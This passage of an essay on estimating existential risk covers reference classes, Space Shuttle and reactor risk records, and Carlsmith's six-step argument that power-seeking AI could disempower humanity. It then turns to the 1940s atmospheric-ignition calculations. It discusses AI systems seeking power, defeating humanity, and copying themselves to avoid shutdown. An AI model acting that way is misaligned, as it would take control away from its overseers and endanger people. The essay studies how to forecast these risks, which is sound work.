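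These forecasters agree about what has happened so far but disagree about which past occasions gave the event a fair chance to happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which faces this problem with reactor accidents, requires plants to be "exchangeable", meaning that past accidents are a guide to a group of plants only if the plants have the same design and run under the same conditions. A computer from 1950 and an AI system that can write software are clearly not exchangeable. Most of the 80 years were therefore not real trials, but leaving them out raises the forecast simply because it shortens the record. An estimate of 83% from four years of data mostly reflects how little data the forecaster has.

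### Three reference classes for AI

The most obvious reference class for advanced AI is past technologies, none of which has caused human extinction. The list of 20 gave 4.5%, but there is no official list, and a list of 200 inventions gives 0.5%. If the list includes only technologies that could conceivably kill everyone, it might contain just nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and two trials give 25%. Those two trials also aren't over, since both technologies still exist.

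Other forecasters compare AI to a more capable species or group that displaces a weaker one. At least four other kinds of human were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, and none survives. Laplace's rule then gives a 5/6, or 83%, chance of extinction for the next species in that position. It isn't clear that our ancestors caused all these extinctions, though, and Neanderthals have descendants among people alive today. The probability is also lower if the class includes every species that has met humans, since most still exist and some, such as rats and pigeons, thrive. Geologists count five great mass extinctions in about 540 million years, which gives a far lower probability of roughly one in four million for a 25-year period, but AI had no opportunity to cause any of them.

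Sceptics often prefer to use past predictions of doom as the reference class. If 100 dated predictions that the world would end had all failed, the rule would give the next one about a 1% chance of coming true. This is a reason to distrust somebody whose only evidence is a feeling that the end is near, but its implications for a warning backed by a specific argument are less clear. A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people act on the warning, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

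*Taboo "Outside View"* distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on a few loosely similar cases. Kokotajlo, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that people sometimes call something a reference class when it is only an analogy. By that standard, all three of these are analogies. Kokotajlo's examples of competing analogies for AI are "a technology" and "a new intelligent species", and applying a formula with n in it to either one doesn't make it a sample.

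### What survivors could not have seen

The record could only ever show zero extinctions, because if humanity had died out in 1962, no forecasters would be alive now to count it. Laplace's rule lowers the estimate after each year without an extinction because such a year is more likely when p is small. But everyone alive to count sees an unbroken run of these years, whatever p is. On this view, survival is no evidence about p, and the forecaster is left with the initial guess. Similarly, anyone able to check a past prediction of extinction will find that it was false.

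Some philosophers disagree and argue that survival is some evidence that the danger was low. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, just as humanity could not have observed its extinction, yet he would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The dispute is unresolved, but a forecaster can mostly avoid it by counting disasters that leave witnesses. Survivors would have recorded a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, for example. The forecaster then has to judge how often a disaster of that size would go on to kill everybody, which needs a separate argument.

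### The Space Shuttle

Engineers have also had to estimate the risk of unprecedented accidents, and some of their estimates can now be checked against a long record. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

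The official responsible for launch safety counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that with special care the figure might fall to just below 1 in 100. Since each shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, the risk per flight from the boosters was double the risk for a single rocket. NASA officials argued for a different reference class, pointing out that the earlier rockets were unmanned and claiming that the chance of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

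Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study found a historical booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Its Johnson Space Center later put the probability of a booster failure, the kind that destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two crews, a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The record is much less useful for judging the other estimates, because the chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is 25% if the risk is 1 in 50 and 24% if it is 1 in 100.

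The early flights may have been more dangerous than the engineers believed. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at each stage, and found that it hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main causes. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. If the risk stayed near that level, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights it did before the first loss. Laplace's rule would have given 1 in 26 after those flights, which is closer to Hamlin's figure than the engineers' 1 in 100. But Hamlin knew which parts had later failed, and this may have raised her estimate.

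The managers' figure didn't come from a model, so this case doesn't show that counting beats elaborate modelling. According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), NASA required its early risk analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, including the 1 in 100,000 for a booster, which led them to an overall risk of one in several thousand. A fuller analysis in 1995, based on the failure rates of components, gave a risk between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. After Challenger, NASA lost one crew in 110 flights, which is within that range, though the 1995 analysts had the advantage of knowing about the first accident.

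Detailed models have also overestimated risk. During the Apollo programme, one put the chance of a successful Moon mission at below 5%. Jones reports that NASA's head feared the numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the analysts had used cautious failure rates for each subsystem, which together made the overall estimate far too pessimistic. People who build AI risk models from deliberately pessimistic inputs could make the same mistake.

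Counting only disasters also leaves out warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights before Challenger, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. The seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so each case showed that the engineers didn't understand the machine. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan in which the near misses before Challenger pointed to a much higher risk than NASA had estimated. A forecaster with no disasters to count can often count partial failures instead.

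The detailed studies were most useful for finding weak parts. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck divided the heat shield into zones. For each zone, they estimated how likely a tile was to come off, how likely its neighbours were to follow, and whether anything vital lay underneath. They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and that some of these were not in the hottest areas. They advised NASA to inspect those tiles and to reinforce the insulation on the fuel tank and boosters, because pieces of it could break off and hit the tiles. They calculated that better maintenance could cut the risk from tiles by about 70%.

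NASA received the report, which warned about falling foam, in 1990. In 2003 a piece of the tank's foam insulation broke a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and the crew died on re-entry. The foam struck a carbon panel on the wing's edge rather than a tile, but Stanford News reports that the warning became important in the investigation. NASA could have inferred from a count of lost crews that the shuttle was dangerous, but not that it should examine the foam.

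### Reactor core melts

A core melt happens when the fuel in a nuclear reactor overheats and melts. By 1975, the type of commercial reactor used in the United States had run for some 200 reactor-years without one. (Ten reactors running for a year make ten reactor-years.) The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years, traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a melt and estimated the chance of each.

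Benjamin and colleagues report that the study predicted a core-melt probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They compare this with the three core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The table adds the probabilities that Laplace's and Jeffreys's rules would have given in 1975.

| Estimate | Core melts per reactor-year | Compared with the later record |
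|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 0 in 200 | 1 in 202 | 25 times too high |
| Jeffreys's rule, 0 in 200 | 1 in 402 | 12 times too high |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | 4 times too low |
| Later record, 3 in 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | |

The elaborate model was much closer than either rule. Laplace's rule could hardly have done well, because after 200 uneventful trials it gives 1 in 202 however safe the reactors are. The study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way, which would just cover the later record.

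The analysts underestimated the risk because they left out some kinds of accident. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a kind the analysts knew about. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the instruments to see what was happening, which the study had not allowed for. Those at Chernobyl made errors of a kind that no risk analysis then covered, and their reactor was a Soviet design outside the study's scope. One accident of a known kind in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, so the analysts were roughly right about the dangers they had considered, but the total rate was several times higher because of those they hadn't.

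Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that, just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. The corresponding factor was about ten for early Soviet Soyuz rockets and about three for the American Atlas. The risk estimate for the Delta needed almost no correction, because its designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, the Thor.

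Even the later record depends on which accidents are counted. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts two major accidents, excluding Three Mile Island, in over 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 10,000. A broader count of accidents that damaged a reactor core gives eight in about 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the historical chance of an accident somewhere in the world within five years at 14% if only the most severe level on the international scale is counted, and at 67% if the four most severe levels are.

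The NRC reasonably objects to using any of these counts for today's plants, since plants differ and their owners have made major safety improvements, often in response to the detailed analyses themselves. But experts without an accident record to guide them have also been overconfident. In 1957 the NRC's predecessor polled experts about a worse accident, in which the containment building also fails. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. An NRC history similarly criticizes the 1975 study's summary for presenting very low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

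### Where the outside view came from

The outside view was meant to solve the problem of omissions like those in the reactor study. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the inside and outside views in a 1993 paper on how managers take risks. They reasoned that planners picture the steps of a project and a few things that might go wrong, but projects can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can picture. The record of finished projects includes delays from all of these causes, foreseen or not. Likewise, the count of 121 rocket failures included failures that no engineer had expected.

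This argument needs a record of similar, completed cases. Kahneman's textbook team had one, and so did the official who counted rocket flights. Kokotajlo opens his essay with someone telling him that forecasters must use the outside view because no one has ever seen AI take off. He replies that this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many past take-offs to examine.

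More broadly, he complains that people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify methods that haven't earned it. He lists things he has heard people call the outside view, including intuitive guesses about how rare an event is and correcting for a supposed bias by an amount that feels right. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive is on both this list and his list of things people call the inside view. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class at all. He also objects when people average an "outside" and an "inside" estimate with intuitive weights and cite Tetlock's tournaments in support, because Tetlock didn't recommend doing this.

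Some readers replied that Kokotajlo went too far. One said that the distinction had often helped him reach accurate beliefs, and that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but nobody wants to ban those words. Another thought that the methods within each list do have something in common, since the outside methods involve looking for patterns and the inside methods involve looking at how things work. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had shown that this difference makes one group more reliable than the other.

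Kokotajlo's position is stronger for events with no precedent, because the evidence for the outside view comes from classes with many completed cases. A forecaster who says "on the outside view, extinction is very unlikely" may be counting technologies, trusting a survey or reacting to how strange the idea sounds, and a listener can't judge the claim without knowing which.

### A procedure for choosing a starting number

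A forecaster should begin with several reference classes, including at least one that an opponent would choose. For each class, the forecaster writes down what counts as a trial, why the trials had a similar chance of producing the event, how many trials there were, and the rule that converts the count into a probability. The claim that "technologies have never killed us" can't support a starting probability until someone supplies these details.

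The forecaster can drop the mass extinctions and the 300,000 years of human history, which fail this test because AI could not have caused anything during nearly all of that time. The remaining classes give figures from 0.5% (the list of 200 inventions) to 83% (the other kinds of human), and these figures don't all cover the same period. The forecaster should report this range, because a single number would hide how little the classes agree.

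Anyone who needs a single number for a decision can take a weighted average, but the highest figures will affect it most. In the NRC's example, a plant's yearly risk probably lies between one in a million and one in 10,000. The middle estimate is one in 100,000, but the average is nearly three times that. The effect is stronger with AI. Someone who gives the comparison with other human species a weight of only a tenth, and uses 1% for everything else, gets an average of about 9%, close to the short argument's one in ten in the original disagreement. Giving the comparison no weight lowers the average to 1%, which is much closer to the elaborate model's one in 200. A large part of that disagreement could therefore come from how much weight each side gives this one comparison.

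The forecaster should also write down in advance what would justify changing the starting number. Removing a known cause of failure is a good reason to lower it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the redesign after Challenger cut the shuttle's risk by about 40%. Near misses are a reason to raise it, and so are findings such as an AI model being able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, which the sceptics in the 2023 experiment named in advance. A detailed model can also justify a change, but the forecaster should allow for what its builders left out. If the hundred-parameter model omits as much as the early analyses of rockets and reactors did, its estimate of one in 200 should be three to ten times higher, or between 1.5% and 5%. If its builders used cautious guesses throughout, as the Apollo analysts did, the estimate should be lower.

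## Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

A forecaster with no past cases of AI catastrophe can still estimate the chance of each step that would lead to one and multiply the results, much as engineers do for reactor accidents. The best-known attempt, Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, covers only the danger that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The table paraphrases his six steps and gives his original figures from 2021. The last two columns show how much the answer changes when each figure changes by up to 20 percentage points.

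| Step (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% | 25% |
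| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| All six | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The highest answer is twenty times the lowest, although none of the three sets of figures seems extreme. Two people who differ by a factor of only 1.65 at each of six steps will differ by a factor of twenty at the end. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and his low-end and high-end figures gave about 1% and 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

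Even if the steps can't narrow the answer to within a factor of ten, they can show where people disagree. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, asked superforecasters about the same six steps, and Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Two people more worried than Carlsmith also gave figures: Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

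| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |

Soares's figures multiply to less than twice the superforecasters' product for the first three steps, but to 180 times their product for the last three. So the two sides roughly agree that dangerous systems are coming and will be hard to make safe, but disagree about whether people could stop them. Carlsmith points out that the gap on step 6 is partly a disagreement about ethics, because the step concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power to AI, so readers can substitute their own figure there.

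### Why each step must assume the earlier ones

The chance that several things all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

so every figure after the first has to describe a world where the earlier steps have already happened. Carlsmith's 40% for step 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. If the first two steps came true, his original figures for the other four would give about 10%.

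Forecasters who forget this can go badly wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance while prediction markets implied 74%.

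An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong candidates pass each of six stages 90% of the time, and weak ones 10% of the time. Before the first stage, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those chances gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is then 82%, and a candidate who keeps passing has about a 90% chance at each later stage. The true chance of passing all six is 27%.

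In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggests that for AI the hidden strength might be very fast technical progress, or a general inability of governments and companies to respond well. Either would make several of the later steps more likely at once. But he doubts that all the steps share a cause, since how hard AI systems are to control has little to do with when they arrive or how well people respond.

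Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them into a small number. The result can be too low because people don't estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, overlook other routes to the outcome, or avoid figures such as 95% because they sound overconfident. Ten stages at 70% each multiply to less than 3%, so a sceptic who keeps adding stages can make almost anything look improbable.

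### Why detailed stories seem too likely

People learned to multiply the probabilities of steps to correct the opposite mistake, which is judging a whole story more probable than one of its parts. A story can't be more probable than any of its parts, because whenever the whole story happens, each part happens too. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule, and they showed how readily people break it. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85% of the students they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

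Another of the experiments found the same error among professional forecasters. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them about the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would break off relations, and typically answered 0.47%. Each group saw only one statement, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, so nobody could have read the short one as "a break without an invasion", the way some of the students may have read "bank teller" as "a bank teller who isn't a feminist". The forecasters who saw the short one probably hadn't thought of Poland.

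Gigerenzer objected that such errors can disappear when people are asked about frequencies, an argument Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked how many of 100 people in a health survey had had heart attacks, and how many were both over 55 and had had heart attacks. About a quarter of respondents made the error, compared with about two thirds when asked for percentages. A forecaster could try the same wording on AI by asking in how many of 100 possible futures each event happens, but those futures are much harder to picture than 100 people.

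A month-by-month story of an AI takeover is therefore likely to seem more probable than it is. So is a detailed story of success, in which an early accident alarms governments, they agree to slow down, and researchers use the time to make AI safe. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good way to correct for this in both cases.

### Why unlisted causes get too little weight

Forecasters can also split an outcome into the different ways it might come about, but this has its own biases. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each one caused. The full diagram had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", which people gave 8%. Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so "all other problems" now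 covered those causes too. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have given it 47%, but they gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. People also gave a cause a larger total share when the diagram split it into two branches.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain such results. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description seems more probable when it names more of the possibilities it covers. Students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

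Someone who lists five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe will therefore tend to give too much probability to the five and too little to everything else. The total could be wrong in either direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how it can be too high. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance and a forecaster rates each at 3%, the total is 30% instead of 10%. Few people do this sum openly. Most just call the case for an outcome disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things would be enough to cause it, and the exaggeration goes unnoticed.

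### Splitting survival instead of catastrophe

Soares thinks that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive and that Carlsmith split the wrong outcome. He argues that if forecasters try to look reasonably unsure about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares tried the exercise himself and got 77% with a three-step version and 69% with all six. The longer list lowered his answer even though he knew about the bias and was trying to avoid it.

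In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) prefers to list what humanity needs to survive, and he names more than a dozen requirements. For example, the leading developers must have enough time to make their systems safe, researchers must foresee every fatal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

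The choice of which outcome to split into steps can matter more than any single probability. Suppose a good outcome requires five things, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. Its chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. If disaster instead requires five things at 80% each, its chance is 33%. A forecaster who puts 80% on every step by default will therefore estimate twice the risk by splitting the good outcome rather than the disaster.

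Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument in positive terms, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that this doesn't test the argument, because the positive version still counts humanity as safe if any one of the six steps fails. He says a real test would list the conditions that safety requires and multiply their probabilities. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival.

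Carlsmith thinks the weakness of this example is the word "needs". A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and people might succeed in less than 20 years. If there is still a 30% chance of survival when at least one of the three conditions is missing, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%.

Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated and that one can substitute for another. For instance, a very good technical solution could make up for poor cooperation. He adds that no list of problems, however long, can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares had left out the step in which an early rogue AI defeats humanity. Soares's argument treats that step as close to certain, and it is where the superforecasters differ from him most.

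Lifland has a better reason to expect high probabilities at some steps. Carlsmith's wording encourages readers to ask whether one AI system would take over, but the danger lasts as long as anyone can build another. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that caused a disaster, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Lifland would start from the conditions under which no developer would release such a system, and ask how likely the world is to reach them. Carlsmith agrees that this matters, but thinks forecasting good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

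Some events require many steps. Carlsmith's example is a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster who didn't split that event into steps would miss why it is so unlikely. Carlsmith also argues that nearly any story of an AI takeover must include the arrival of capable systems, great damage and a loss of human control. That seems right, and it makes his steps closer to real requirements than most of the items on Soares's list. He concedes that steps 2 and 3 are less strict, because someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity or release one by accident, and he would add a percentage point or two to his total for such cases. But Soares's objection still stands that even a sound list of steps gives too low an answer if people are reluctant to assign high probabilities.

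### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to. The worst example he gives is the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death so that future doctors can revive them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones, and that he wanted cryonics to work. He admits that it is very hard to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened. But he notes that Yudkowsky gives only two cases, too few to show that the method usually fails.

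Kaufman's evidence comes from online business. Companies often estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who click on an advertisement, the share of those who open an account, and so on. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But these companies can measure each step among people who completed the earlier ones, so they get conditional figures without having to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

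In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported a study in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse.

This pattern follows from how errors combine. If each of six figures is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. That is much better than a direct guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is usually within a factor of two. Errors that are not independent may not cancel. If all six figures are too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of about 11.

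A forecast of AI catastrophe meets one of these conditions, because direct guesses differ enormously. It probably fails the other, because the same person supplies all six figures, and their optimism or pessimism is likely to skew each one the same way. The experiments also concerned quantities that the researchers could look up, unlike the chance of a catastrophe. Tetlock advises forecasters to break hard questions into parts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the project's evidence, but the project's training combined several techniques, so its success doesn't show how much this one contributed.

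### Chains built from imperfect concepts

Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities assumes that the steps have clear meanings. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the risk at around 10%, doubts that they do. Sempere thinks many of the original arguments came from imagining AI that has little in common with today's systems. Words such as "goal" or "self-improvement" may fit today's systems only loosely, and an argument that uses them repeatedly can go wrong even if every step looks valid.

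He draws a comparison with an argument for taxing land values that has convinced many clever people but has a flaw in its concept of land value. The argument is that the tax does no economic harm, because nobody can make more land and so taxing its value can't discourage production. But an official has to measure what the land would be worth without its buildings, and that step may introduce harm that nobody would find by checking the argument's logic.

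For example, one forecaster in Good Judgment's survey gave two different answers because "strategic awareness", part of Carlsmith's step 1, could mean two things. As a group, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that systems of the kind in step 1 would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. The definitions differ, so these answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wonders whether the difference can justify so large a gap.

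Sempere's remedy is to ask how likely the model is to be roughly right, and what the risk would be if it isn't. The forecaster then combines the two:

risk = P(model right) × risk according to the model + P(model wrong) × risk otherwise

Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 50% chance of being right and would put the risk at 5% without it. If the model's estimate is 80%, the combined risk is 42.5%, about half the model's figure. If the model's estimate is 0.2%, the combined risk is 2.6%, 13 times the model's figure. Doubt about concepts therefore lowers confident predictions of doom, as Sempere intended, but it raises very small estimates, which long chains of multiplication tend to produce, by a much larger factor.

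### Checks for a reader

One way to check an estimate made by multiplying probabilities is to reverse the framing. For Carlsmith's argument, that means listing what would have to go right for humanity to keep control, giving each item a probability, and seeing whether the result and the original 5% add up to about 100%. If the probability of keeping control comes out at 40%, at least one set of figures is wrong. The first places to look are items that aren't strictly necessary and figures between 40% and 80% that were chosen mainly because they sounded modest.

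Merging steps tests whether the number of steps has affected the answer. Carlsmith's three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, almost the same as his six-step estimate. He warns that this is weak reassurance, since he was by then used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the short version to people who have never seen the long one.

The reader should also check for missing routes by listing possible ones before seeing the author's list, because people given the incomplete car diagram rarely thought of what it left out. Even rough figures for the additional routes will show whether they matter. A route that adds one percentage point changes little if the total is 30%, but it triples a total of half a per cent.

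Finally, the forecaster should compare the product with a direct estimate of the same outcome. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the two differed, and in which direction. Their median for all six steps together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. Part of that gap may be arithmetical, since the median of many people's products needn't equal the product of their medians, so it's best to compare each person's two figures separately. If the figures differ, the forecaster has to find out why. A vivid story may have inflated the direct estimate, or the probability for one step may have been set too low.

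The hundred-parameter model in the original disagreement gave a risk of one in 200. Multiplying eight steps at 50% each gives one in 256. If the model multiplies about eight steps, its builders could have reached nearly the same answer by assigning 50% to every step without knowing anything about them.

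## Judging when a detailed mechanism deserves trust

Carlsmith had to set the probabilities of his six steps by judgment. Physicists and chemists can sometimes do better, because they know laws that hold in conditions nobody has created. An engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will hold a lorry before any lorry has crossed it. People who build detailed models of new dangers often believe they have this kind of knowledge. Four past cases with known outcomes help show when that belief is justified.

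### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The heat from fusion would fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the analysis that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up in 1946, a year after the first test.

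The three physicists compared two rates. Very hot air would gain energy from fusion, but it would also lose energy, because electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei and the X-rays escape through the transparent air around them. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. They therefore calculated, for each temperature,

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

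A value below 1 would mean danger. Since they didn't know the true rate of fusion, they exaggerated it by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other hard enough to touch would fuse. They also assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought likely.

Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. That margin is thin, but it applied only at around 100 billion degrees, and a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius would have had to reach that temperature. Bethe (1946) put the air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, where losses exceed gains by a far larger factor.

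The calculation is a bound, which shows that a quantity must lie on one side of a limit without estimating the quantity itself. Konopinski and his colleagues could be badly wrong about the fusion rate and still be right about the atmosphere, as long as they had overestimated the rate. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure it and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

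Bethe added an argument that did not depend on the fusion calculation. The elements of air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres reach about 20 million degrees. If those elements could burn quickly at any lower temperature, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He treated this as supplementary evidence because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

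*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter to a government official, describes a later and more extreme check, run on computers at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Laboratory staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the largest bomb ever tested, and again assumed that nitrogen fuses far more easily than it does. The burning stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. They also simulated a sea with over a hundred times the real amount of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and it didn't burn either.

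Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 report omitted a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests had doubled the share of this carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The omission didn't affect the report's conclusion, because the reaction doesn't help to keep air burning. A modeller can therefore miss a real reaction and still have a sound bound, provided the reaction's effect is smaller than the margin.

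Konopinski and his colleagues did not give a probability of disaster. The famous figure comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no basis for the number in Konopinski's report. When Kent asked Bethe through an intermediary, Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

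### The bomb that was twice as powerful as predicted

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

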